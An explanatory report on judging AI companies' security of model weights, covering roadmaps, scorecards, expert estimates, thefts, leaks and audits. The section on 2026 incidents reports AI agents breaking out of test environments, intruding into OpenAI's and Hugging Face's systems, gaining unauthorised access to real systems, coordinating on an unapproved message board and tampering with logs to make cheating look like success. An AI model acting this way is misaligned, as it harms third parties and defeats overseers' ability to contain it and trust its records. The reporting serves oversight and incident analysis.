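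The security goal has no comparable figures. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of key improvements by 1 July 2027, without defining the phrase. If the list had fifty items, forty would probably count, but the missing ten could include the one needed to stop a thief. Anthropic introduces the goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link, so a majority is a strange measure of success. A better target would specify which improvements must be finished regardless of the others.

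Anthropic has redacted parts of the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. The full version goes to the board, the trust that can request outside reviews of the Risk Reports, and every full-time employee. Because so many people can read the full version, the redactions probably protect the information better from rivals, ordinary criminals and the public than from a capable intelligence agency.

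In October, Anthropic added physical security to the goal because it is building more of its own data centres. It also added platform security because it increasingly runs its software directly on physical machines. These facts are useful to outsiders, who would otherwise assume that most of the risk was still at the large cloud companies.

### Isolated networks and signed outputs

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes the company's more ambitious security research. In February Anthropic listed seven possible projects, and by April it had chosen two. The projects it did not choose included a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs and a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's life. The study might have helped to answer Habryka's concern about cloud providers. Anthropic may be working on either project in some other form.

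One of the chosen projects was a small-scale model of how the company would work under extreme security, with networks cut off from the outside. In May, Anthropic postponed the first stage from the 15th to the end of September to concentrate on its broader list of improvements. It said early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, which is when it thought powerful AI might arrive. This was a significant concession because RAND's highest security level depends on such networks.

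By October, Anthropic was more optimistic. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to see how much productivity it would lose. It now plans to run some models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". The two statements are compatible because this plan is narrower than moving all research and training there. Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the original goal, though it says it did not focus on the matching physical protections that the goal had also included.

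The other project deals with tampering. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, so that an intruder could not secretly replace or alter the model. As part of this work, the company began signing all the text that passes between its models internally, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. This is weak evidence about how the check would handle deliberate attacks, but it does show that the check can detect something in normal operation. Few other statements about Anthropic's security provide even that much evidence.

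The dates may be a bigger problem than the vague targets. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. Its examples include the two research projects and a system that records and analyses all its critical AI development, due in January, but not the broad list of security improvements, due in July. If the models improve as quickly as Anthropic considers plausible, it could have an automated AI researcher to protect months before it finishes those improvements.

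Anthropic also limits what it promises about its existing protections. It says it will maintain their rigour but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This statement covers both standards and is fair, because no defender can guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting. But it also means that Anthropic could keep every promise about its controls while those controls became less effective.

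### Changes after the summer's incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed several cases in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company has since reduced standing access to systems that contain weights and customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and expanded its monitoring. In an earlier effort, about 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

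These announcements also allow some inferences about Anthropic's earlier security. If Anthropic has only recently begun to block outgoing traffic by default, at least some clusters must previously have allowed it. If it has reduced standing access, some people previously had standing access they didn't need. Both inferences are consistent with the 2025 report, in which Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and applied two-person approval to the weights themselves, not to every system that contained them. But a reader of that report could not have known how much room for improvement remained.

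### Anthropic's disclosures side by side

| | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | People with basic technical training who seek weapons of mass destruction; Anthropic withholds its detailed threat models | Lists of the groups that ASL-3 should stop and the groups it excludes |
| Controls described | How Anthropic trains classifiers, monitors conversations, responds to jailbreaks and exempts trusted customers | Four controls explained in 2025 and many others named; ten listed in August 2026, six of them with redacted caveats |
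| Test results published | Hours, attempts and successful jailbreaks from reward programmes; 24 comparisons of automated and human attacks | No results of simulated thefts in the ASL-3 report or the roadmap; partial results on imitation through the service |
| Outside review | Paid outside attackers, and independent tests such as FAR.AI's | Audits of the controls' design, with findings unpublished, and four certifications |

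Published information about security compares well with that about deployment in the first row of the table. In the second row, the gap is mostly that companies have published less detail about security. The gap is larger in the last two rows.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

OpenAI's account of what it changed after the attack on Hugging Face is mainly about containing its own models, but cutting a computing cluster off from the internet would also hinder a person trying to copy the weights out over the network.

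OpenAI's escape tests, in which its strongest models try to break out, are one of the few kinds of security test that a company can easily repeat. OpenAI controls the program that acts as the attacker, so it can run the same test thousands of times and count the successes. A published escape rate would be the closest security equivalent of a jailbreak rate. It would be especially valuable for GPT-6 Astra because that model is skilled at cyberattacks. It would not measure protection against a bribed employee or a tampered supply chain.

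Google DeepMind's framework is in one respect more exact about security than about deployment, because it uses security levels based on RAND's scale. An outsider can look up the measures RAND recommends at a given level and the attackers those measures should stop. But the level is a target, and it does not show which measures Google has put in place or whether anyone has tested them.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework, two of the twelve that METR analysed, both cover deployment and the security of model weights. The outside evidence on xAI, the developer of Grok, is mostly about deployment, because FAR.AI's tests covered only jailbreaks.

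Meta's position is different because it has published the weights of many of its models, and those weights no longer need protection from theft. Its security standard matters for the models whose weights it has not published, so a general statement about "Meta's models" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which ones it covers.

Some companies reveal little about either standard. The five developers in the 2025 transparency index that disclosed no measures against weight theft also described their deployment safeguards only in general terms, if at all.

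## What scorecards and expert estimates measure

Several researchers have tried to compare AI companies' security from the outside. Most count what each company has published or grade what it has promised. A few have guessed how secure the companies are. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Counting what companies publish

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. The companies averaged 52% across all 30 questions but only 17% on weight security, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

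The weight-security score came from three questions, on cybersecurity practices, insider-threat programmes and limits on staff access. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each got credit for two, and the average implies that Google and Amazon got credit for one each. Only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat programme. Each question was worth a third of the score, so a short public description of such a programme could have raised a company's score by 33 percentage points.

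A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, either because a company had published nothing relevant or because its documents proved too little. The companies had never promised to publish this evidence, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. OpenAI, for example, got no point for insider threats but may well have had a programme it did not describe.

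A score of zero may reveal little about whether a company has an insider programme. Suppose, hypothetically, that twelve of the sixteen companies had programmes but only one of the twelve said so. A reader who knew this would put the chance that a given company had a programme at 75% before seeing its score and 73% after seeing a zero, because eleven of the remaining fifteen companies would have one. A "yes" is much better evidence, because a company that describes an insider programme probably has one, although the description doesn't show whether the programme would catch anybody.

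Some signatories also had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment is a poor fit for companies that largely do not develop models. Meta had a different reason to say little. Wang and colleagues judged each company by its flagship model, and Meta had already published the weights of its flagship.

The scoring made the gap look larger than it was. The commitment on watermarking and tracing AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. Companies with little to protect got no points on weight security. But the gap remains among the large developers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 44% on weight security, even though each scored at least 66% overall.

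Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed 76% of the time before discussing their differences. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. They settled each disagreement by discussion and published their reasons. The broad pattern is probably reliable, but a one-question difference between two companies' weight-security scores means very little.

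### Are the written promises weaker?

A company can make strong promises while publishing little about what it has done. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of the same twelve companies that METR had analysed. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They considered only the frameworks, not system cards, research papers or anything else, so their scores measure only what the companies have committed to do.

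Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42, the third-highest scorer, write its framework. They disclose this connection and publish the reasoning behind every score.

Two groups of criteria allow a direct comparison of security with deployment. One covers protection targets, which state how well the protection must work once a model becomes dangerous. The other covers the measures for meeting those targets, including whether the company gives any proof that they will work well enough.

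| Company | Security targets | Deployment targets | Security measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 5% | 43% | 40% | 40% |
| G42 | 45% | 25% | 34% | 30% |
| Meta | 38% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 63% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 5% | 49% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 25% | 74% | 25% |
| xAI | 13% | 25% | 0% | 19% |
| NVIDIA | 13% | 5% | 30% | 19% |
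| Magic | 25% | 13% | 6% | 15% |
| Naver | 5% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 13% | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| Average | 25% | 18% | 27% | 25% |

Seven companies scored higher on security targets than on deployment targets, and only OpenAI and xAI scored lower. Google DeepMind scored highest because it refers to RAND's security levels and explains why each dangerous capability calls for a particular level. Numerical targets are rare for either standard. No company scored above 10% on numerical deployment targets, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

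The small lead for security measures depends on Amazon, which describes its security infrastructure over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. Without Amazon, the average for security measures drops to 23%, slightly below the average for deployment measures. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and had probably already built much of this infrastructure for its cloud customers.

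Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies specify security measures more precisely than deployment measures. They compare the best score in each area, 74% for security and 40% for deployment, and suggest that security teams can borrow established methods from cybersecurity while deployment teams have fewer such methods to draw on. This plausibly explains Amazon's score, but the typical company scores about the same in both areas, with medians of about 27% for security and 25% for deployment.

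The averages also don't show what each framework leaves out. OpenAI describes security measures for "High" capability models in detail but declines to state what would count as sufficient security, so readers can't tell which thieves the measures should stop. Google DeepMind names the security level it is aiming for but gives few of the measures it would use to reach it.

Overall, the written commitments on security are no weaker than those on deployment. The frameworks also contain about as much proof that the security measures would meet their targets. On this criterion, the companies averaged 14% for security and 15% for deployment. Amazon got the best score, 50%, for using mathematical methods to verify some of its security controls. For outside verification, the averages were 7% for security and 5% for deployment. The shortage of evidence on security appears mainly outside the frameworks,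 in published test results.

These grades don't measure whether a commitment is good. A company that committed to an audit by incompetent auditors could get the same credit as one that committed to using the best. Companies also break their commitments, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Anthropic's grades are also out of date, because Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

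Graders can also read the same company's framework quite differently. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes regular report cards on AI companies. In the winter 2025 edition, it compared the frameworks with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, companies should define which attackers their security should stop, protect unreleased weights and guard against insiders. The institute noted that Anthropic clearly defined its attackers, but the entry on Meta's protective measures listed only deployment safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release. Stelling and colleagues had given Meta 75% for describing its security targets in words, because its framework describes how tightly the company will restrict access to its most dangerous models.

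The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The grades combine marks in six areas, none of them devoted to security, so a better mark for governance or current harms would raise a company's overall grade even if its model weights were no more secure.

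The institute's seven reviewers relied on public data and information from the companies, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond to the institute's survey. This may partly explain their low grades, although it is fair to grade a company lower on openness for not responding.

### Guesses at the actual level

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. The companies could no longer argue that these models were safe because the models lacked dangerous abilities, so safety depended on safeguards. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the scorecard AI Lab Watch, examined whether the companies' claims about those safeguards were believable. Stein-Perlman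 thought the models needed SL3 security because criminals might steal the weights and publish them.

He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their deployment safeguards were robust, though not a complete case. Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI claimed to have "filters" without explaining what they were. On security, he had little more to go on than the companies' own claims.

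Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised criminals and corporate spies. He thought this would be adequate if the claim was true, but considered the exclusion of so many insiders dubious. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks without specifying the attackers, and he guessed that its security was slightly above SL2. Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2, which he found entirely credible but too low for its models. xAI said it could stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. He considered this very implausible, arguing that few technology companies are that secure and that even Google did not claim to be.

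xAI had therefore made a stronger claim than Google DeepMind and a much less believable one. A scorecard that gave credit for the level a company claimed would have ranked the two the wrong way round, if Stein-Perlman was right. But he hadn't inspected either company. He was judging from what is normal in the industry and from how little xAI had shown, which is a reasonable way to start but could easily be wrong about a particular company.

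Stein-Perlman had earlier admitted that he had trouble scoring security for AI Lab Watch, because it was hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria based on public information. He asked for criteria that would show what was good about Google's security. One reader pointed out that Google used hardware login keys, which some other companies did not use reliably, but was unsure what a good checklist would contain.

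Google also scores lower on the other scorecards than its reputation for security would suggest. It got credit on only one of Wang and colleagues' three questions about weight security, fewer than OpenAI or Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 25% for its security measures, about a third of Amazon's score. Yet Lisa Thiergart, a security specialist, said that most people regard Google as a leader in security. It seems more likely that the scorecards are missing something than that Google's reputation is too good, because a company gets no credit on them for good security that it doesn't describe.

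Thiergart (2025) also estimated the companies' actual levels, in a talk published that May called *Security*. She thought that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and that some were still much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three years.

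She said that this was her own estimate and that no company had stated its level publicly. She probably knew more than most outsiders, because her work brings her into contact with the companies, but she named none of them and described no method, so nobody else can check how she reached the estimate. The range is also wide, since a determined criminal syndicate should fail against SL3 but might well succeed against SL2.

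She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, and this remark may be more useful than her estimate. RAND's measures for SL2 include keeping the weights only on servers, so any company that still had weights on researchers' hardware had not finished SL2. Readers can't tell which companies she meant, but a company could confirm or deny this far more easily than a claim about its security level.

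Stein-Perlman and Thiergart broadly agree, but this lends only modest support to either of them. They work in a small field and may have heard the same things from the same people. They may also have been measuring different things. Stein-Perlman mainly asked which attackers a company could stop, whereas Thiergart seems to have meant how far companies had implemented the measures at each level.

The newer evidence is much vaguer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It says that the measures at the lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". This remark is not an assessment of any company, and it concerns know-how, which is harder to protect than weights because it is also in people's heads and conversations.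 At the upper end of the scale, Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that no frontier developer could stop the attackers ASL-3 excludes.

The true levels could be almost anywhere between these two statements. The 2025 estimates are also too old to use as current figures. Companies have added defences since then, but attackers now have better AI models, so a company that kept all its controls could still have dropped a level.

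### When scores and security come apart

A company can outscore another on both scorecards even though its model weights are much easier to steal. A company that publishes its insider programme, access rules and encryption standards, and commits to SL3, would get full marks on Wang and colleagues' three questions and do well on Stelling and colleagues' scorecard, even if a forgotten administrator account could still reach the weights. A second company might pay specialists to break in twice a year and fix everything they find, but publish only one vague paragraph about taking security seriously. It would score close to zero.

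Companies with better security probably publish somewhat more about it, since they have more to describe. But a scorecard can weaken that connection, because companies that know researchers will look for an insider programme have a reason to publish a paragraph about one, whether or not they improve it. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Even those commitments have some use, because regulators and customers can later ask whether companies kept them.

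| Instrument | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Count of published evidence for sixteen companies, to the end of 2024 | Most signatories had published little or nothing about protecting weights | A company that scored zero had no protection |
| Grades for twelve written frameworks | Promises about security were about as detailed as promises about deployment, and both were thin | Companies kept the promises, or the measures worked |
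| Future of Life Institute's overall grades, July 2026 | How a panel judged each company's general approach to safety | A ranking of companies by weight security |
| Stein-Perlman's reading of four companies, August 2025 | Which public claims an informed outsider found believable | Any company's actual level |
| Thiergart's estimate, May 2025 | An expert in contact with the companies thought most had not yet fully reached SL3 | The level of a named company, or the position in late 2026 |

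Nobody has shown how well any of these scores predicts real security. A researcher could test this by comparing companies' scores with the results of independent attempts to steal their model weights, ideally with the same attackers and the same amount of time at each company. A similar comparison is already possible for jailbreaks, because FAR.AI has run the same attacks on four companies' models and anyone can compare its results with the deployment grades. Companies rarely publish the test results needed to do this for security. Even if all twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study cooperated fully, the researcher could detect only a strong relationship from twelve results.

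## What thefts, leaks and other incidents reveal

The most obvious check on a company's security is whether anyone has stolen from it. No AI company has publicly reported the theft of a leading model's weights, but a theft could go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. A company that does notice a theft may also decide not to disclose it.

### From a theft to a public report

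The public learns of a theft only if somebody steals the weights, somebody detects it, and somebody who knows about it discloses it, whether by choice or because a law requires it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies detect half of all thefts and that 40% of the detected ones become public. The public would then hear about 20% of thefts and miss the other 80%. If three thefts had happened, and the outcome of each was independent of the others, the chance of hearing about none of them would be:

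0.8³ = 0.512

Silence should still change an outsider's mind a little. Take somebody who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that three thefts have happened and an 80% chance that none has. Silence is certain if there were no thefts, and 51% likely if there were three. By Bayes' rule, the chance of three thefts is now:

(0.2 × 0.512) / (0.2 × 0.512 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.11

The estimate falls from 20% to about 11%, which is still far too high to rule out the thefts. The size of the drop depends on the two invented rates.

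| Thefts detected | Detected thefts disclosed | Chance that three thefts produce no report | A 20% estimate falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 51% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 88% | 18% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. Assuming independence also makes a lack of reports look more informative than it is. If half of companies detected every theft and the other half detected none, three thefts from the same company would produce no report 61% of the time. A company may also take years to detect a theft, so a lack of reported thefts from the past six months is less informative than a lack from 2023.

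### OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. According to The Star's reprint of the article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The account relies on two anonymous sources.

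OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or anyone else in law enforcement. Many people therefore knew about it for about 15 months before it became news.

OpenAI's executives reportedly had two reasons for keeping quiet about the hack. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and, as far as they knew, was a private person who was not working for another country. The first reason would also let a company keep quiet about the theft of its model weights, since they aren't customer data either, although OpenAI might well have treated such a theft differently. The second reason depended on OpenAI's own view of who the hacker was, which it did not ask the FBI to help check.

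The intrusion also caused a dispute inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Outsiders did not know about the dispute until the article appeared, and even then they had no way to tell who was right.

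### Nineteen months at Google

A criminal case gives a much fuller account of one theft. Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on its AI data centres and had permission to see confidential documents about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded those documents to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. The charges did not concern model weights.

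According to prosecutors, Google's security included guards, cameras, two-step logins, a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers, and an alert that triggered when an employee's door badge and login were used in different places. Prosecutors probably described Google's security favorably, because in a trade-secrets case they have to show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secrets. Ding avoided immediate detection by changing the format of the documents before uploading them.

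In early December 2023, Google noticed new uploads that Ding had made from China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Google searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one.

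Google had therefore recorded the theft long before anyone there recognised it. A company can truthfully report, as Anthropic does, that it logs network activity, and still miss a theft recorded in those logs.

The Justice Department made the case public in March 2024, a little over two months after Google found the earlier uploads. For *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, TechTarget asked Google how Ding had evaded detection. Google replied that it had strict safeguards and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. This did not answer the question, and most of what outsiders know comes from the prosecutors. When a company does not report an incident to the police, as OpenAI did not in 2023, prosecutors produce no public account like this one.

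The case also shows how hard it is to tell what kind of attacker a company has faced. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew, at the time of the thefts, that they would benefit the Chinese government.

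Ding's theft convictions stand, and on 1 September he was sentenced to 12 months less a day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He is appealing. Anthropic's 2025 policy distinguished between ordinary employees and those compromised by a state. An FBI investigation and an 11-day trial could not convince the judge that Ding had a link to a state, so a company's security team can hardly expect to recognise such a link during a theft.

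### A stolen key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the Microsoft cloud email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had stolen a signing key, which let them forge proof that they were legitimate users. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concludes that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

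Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. After the intrusion, it investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer. Nine months later, it still did not know how or when the hackers got the key.

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, the State Department, which noticed strange activity on 15 June 2023 and reported it the next day. The department had written its own alert, using a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. Few other victims had that log, and Microsoft couldn't give them the historical records because it had never collected them.

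The hackers gave themselves away by using the key on Microsoft's systems. Someone who had stolen a model's weights would not need to return to the developer's systems, so the developer might have no later chance to notice the theft. Copying weights is easier to detect than copying a signing key because weights are far larger, but only if somebody is watching or the company keeps the records. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun before the date Microsoft published, because Microsoft based that date on standard 30-day logs. Google could uncover Ding's uploads after 19 months because it still had his history.

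Microsoft told the public about the attack on 11 July 2023, less than four weeks after the State Department's warning. In September it published a probable cause for the theft of the key, but in November it admitted to the Board that the statement was inaccurate. It didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Without an outside investigation, readers might have gone on believing that Microsoft had found out how the key was stolen.

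### Leaks and unauthorised users in 2026

Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a small group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it would offer the model only to selected companies. The group had used the model regularly since then, according to the article. Bloomberg published the story about two weeks after the access began.

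One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group therefore got in by exploiting two weak points outside Anthropic. It reportedly still had access when the story came out, which suggests that Anthropic either had not noticed or had not managed to cut it off.

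Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's environment, and The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group could use the model but had not taken the weights. The case is still relevant to security because suppliers were one of the four routes of entry Anthropic had considered in 2025. It also shows that a short list of approved customers provides little protection if someone at a contractor can get round it.

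Companies have also exposed material by mistake. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic left nearly 2,000 source code files public for about three hours. Details of Mythos had earlier been visible in an unprotected database. OpenAI accidentally let some paying users select unreleased models, including GPT-5.5, in its coding product. The site covers investment news and gives few details, so its figures are weaker evidence than a court record.

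These leaks became public quickly because people outside the companies could see them. A thief usually wants nobody to know about the theft, so known incidents probably over-represent embarrassing mistakes relative to careful thefts.

### Agents outside their test environments

The largest incidents of 2026 involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. These incidents provide evidence about how well companies contain and monitor their own models, but no evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

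OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests in July. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face. A research model for internal use, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, although one of its founders suspected a frontier AI company. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs the events from a talk by OpenAI. By his account, OpenAI found during its own investigation that its agents had Hugging Face credentials, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI then learned that Hugging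 Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were behind the attack.

The behaviour first emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Like Google, OpenAI had some of the information it needed but did not recognise what it meant in time.

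Anthropic's incidents took longer to come to light. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, because an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The earliest case was in April, and Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. These dates come from Anthropic's reply to questions from Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, as reported in a follow-up letter from his office.

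Anthropic therefore went about three months without detecting the first incident, then took a week to find and disclose all three. Casar argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. He was writing as a critic, but the dates support him, since Anthropic started looking only after a competitor's failure became public. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. That incident concerned how the model used its access rather than a faulty barrier.

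### What the incident reports added

Readers learned from these incidents some of the ways companies' protections had failed, who noticed, and which warnings staff had missed. They also learned that a model can break out of a test, a risk that can be obscured by how the frameworks divide up safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defines the goal of security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, and puts harm that models cause on their own under alignment, which means making models behave as intended. When a model breaks out of a test, both security and alignment have failed, as OpenAI concluded about its own case.

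OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company was better equipped to detect unsafe behaviour in its public products than in its own research. The claim is plausible but generous to OpenAI, since an attack is much easier to recognise in old records than while it is happening. A warning would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had already let other warnings pass.

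In the same report, OpenAI says it plans tighter network and access controls across its research systems, regular automated security testing, more monitoring and a centralised process for responding to incidents. Outsiders can reasonably infer that these measures were incomplete in July, which they could not have learned from OpenAI's framework because it was written before the incident.

OpenAI also let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated why the agents acted as they did. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board to work together, and that agents had tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look like success (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).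 Log tampering also matters for theft, because investigators rely on logs to find out what happened.

The three investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But Greenblatt says OpenAI decided that the incident ran from 7 to 13 July. The published report gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Both periods exclude May, when the behaviour first appeared, so readers depend mainly on OpenAI for what its staff knew and ignored in the early weeks. The investigators had no mandate to judge how well OpenAI protects its model weights.

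METR has since called for companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be a natural candidate to do this work, but the limits on its own investigation are a good argument for adopting it.

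In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its checks before release had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour, and that it had added tests for it. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR.

OpenAI published its technical report about six weeks after the attack, which suggests that a company can explain a serious security failure in detail without waiting years. But OpenAI had less choice than usual, because Hugging Face had already gone public and somebody else might have revealed OpenAI's part if it had stayed quiet. If OpenAI's model weights were stolen, nobody outside the company would have a similar reason to disclose it.

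### Why incidents can't rank companies

| Incident | Who noticed | Who told the public | Time from start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's forum | Not reported | The press | More than a year |
| Ding's theft from Google | Google | The Justice Department | Nearly two years |
| Intrusion into Microsoft's cloud | The State Department | Microsoft | About eight weeks from the first known use of the key; unknown from its theft |
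| Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview | Not reported | The press | About two weeks |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days from 7 July; two weeks for OpenAI's role |
| Claude's unauthorised access during tests | Anthropic | Anthropic | About three months |

Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure is the only case in the table where the company responsible for the weakness is known to have both found and announced the problem. The delays in the table are probably shorter than those of incidents in general, because a model theft from 2025 that comes to light only in 2029 would not be in the table yet.

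A company can also look worse because it is better at finding and admitting problems. If one company suffers two intrusions, detects 90% of intrusions and discloses all that it detects, the public will hear about 1.8 of them on average. If another suffers ten, detects 30% and discloses a fifth of those it detects, the public will hear about 0.6. Someone who ranked the companies by their public record would rate the second as more secure, even though it had five times as many intrusions.

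The incidents show only that particular weaknesses existed at particular times. Google missed Ding's uploads for 19 months, but nobody knows whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have caught him sooner. The Cyber Safety Review Board was able to compare Microsoft with other cloud providers by questioning those providers about their practices. It found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked, which it could not have learned by counting their reported breaches.

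## Audits, certificates and confidential review

An outside reviewer could assess an AI company's security much as the Cyber Safety Review Board assessed Microsoft's. The company would show the reviewer its control settings, logs and unrepaired faults, and the reviewer would publish its conclusion but not the evidence. Readers would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the reviewer examined the right systems and was free to publish an unfavorable conclusion.

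### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 Type 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Both come from confidential reviews, and reports and certificates like these are the most common outside evidence about a technology company's security.

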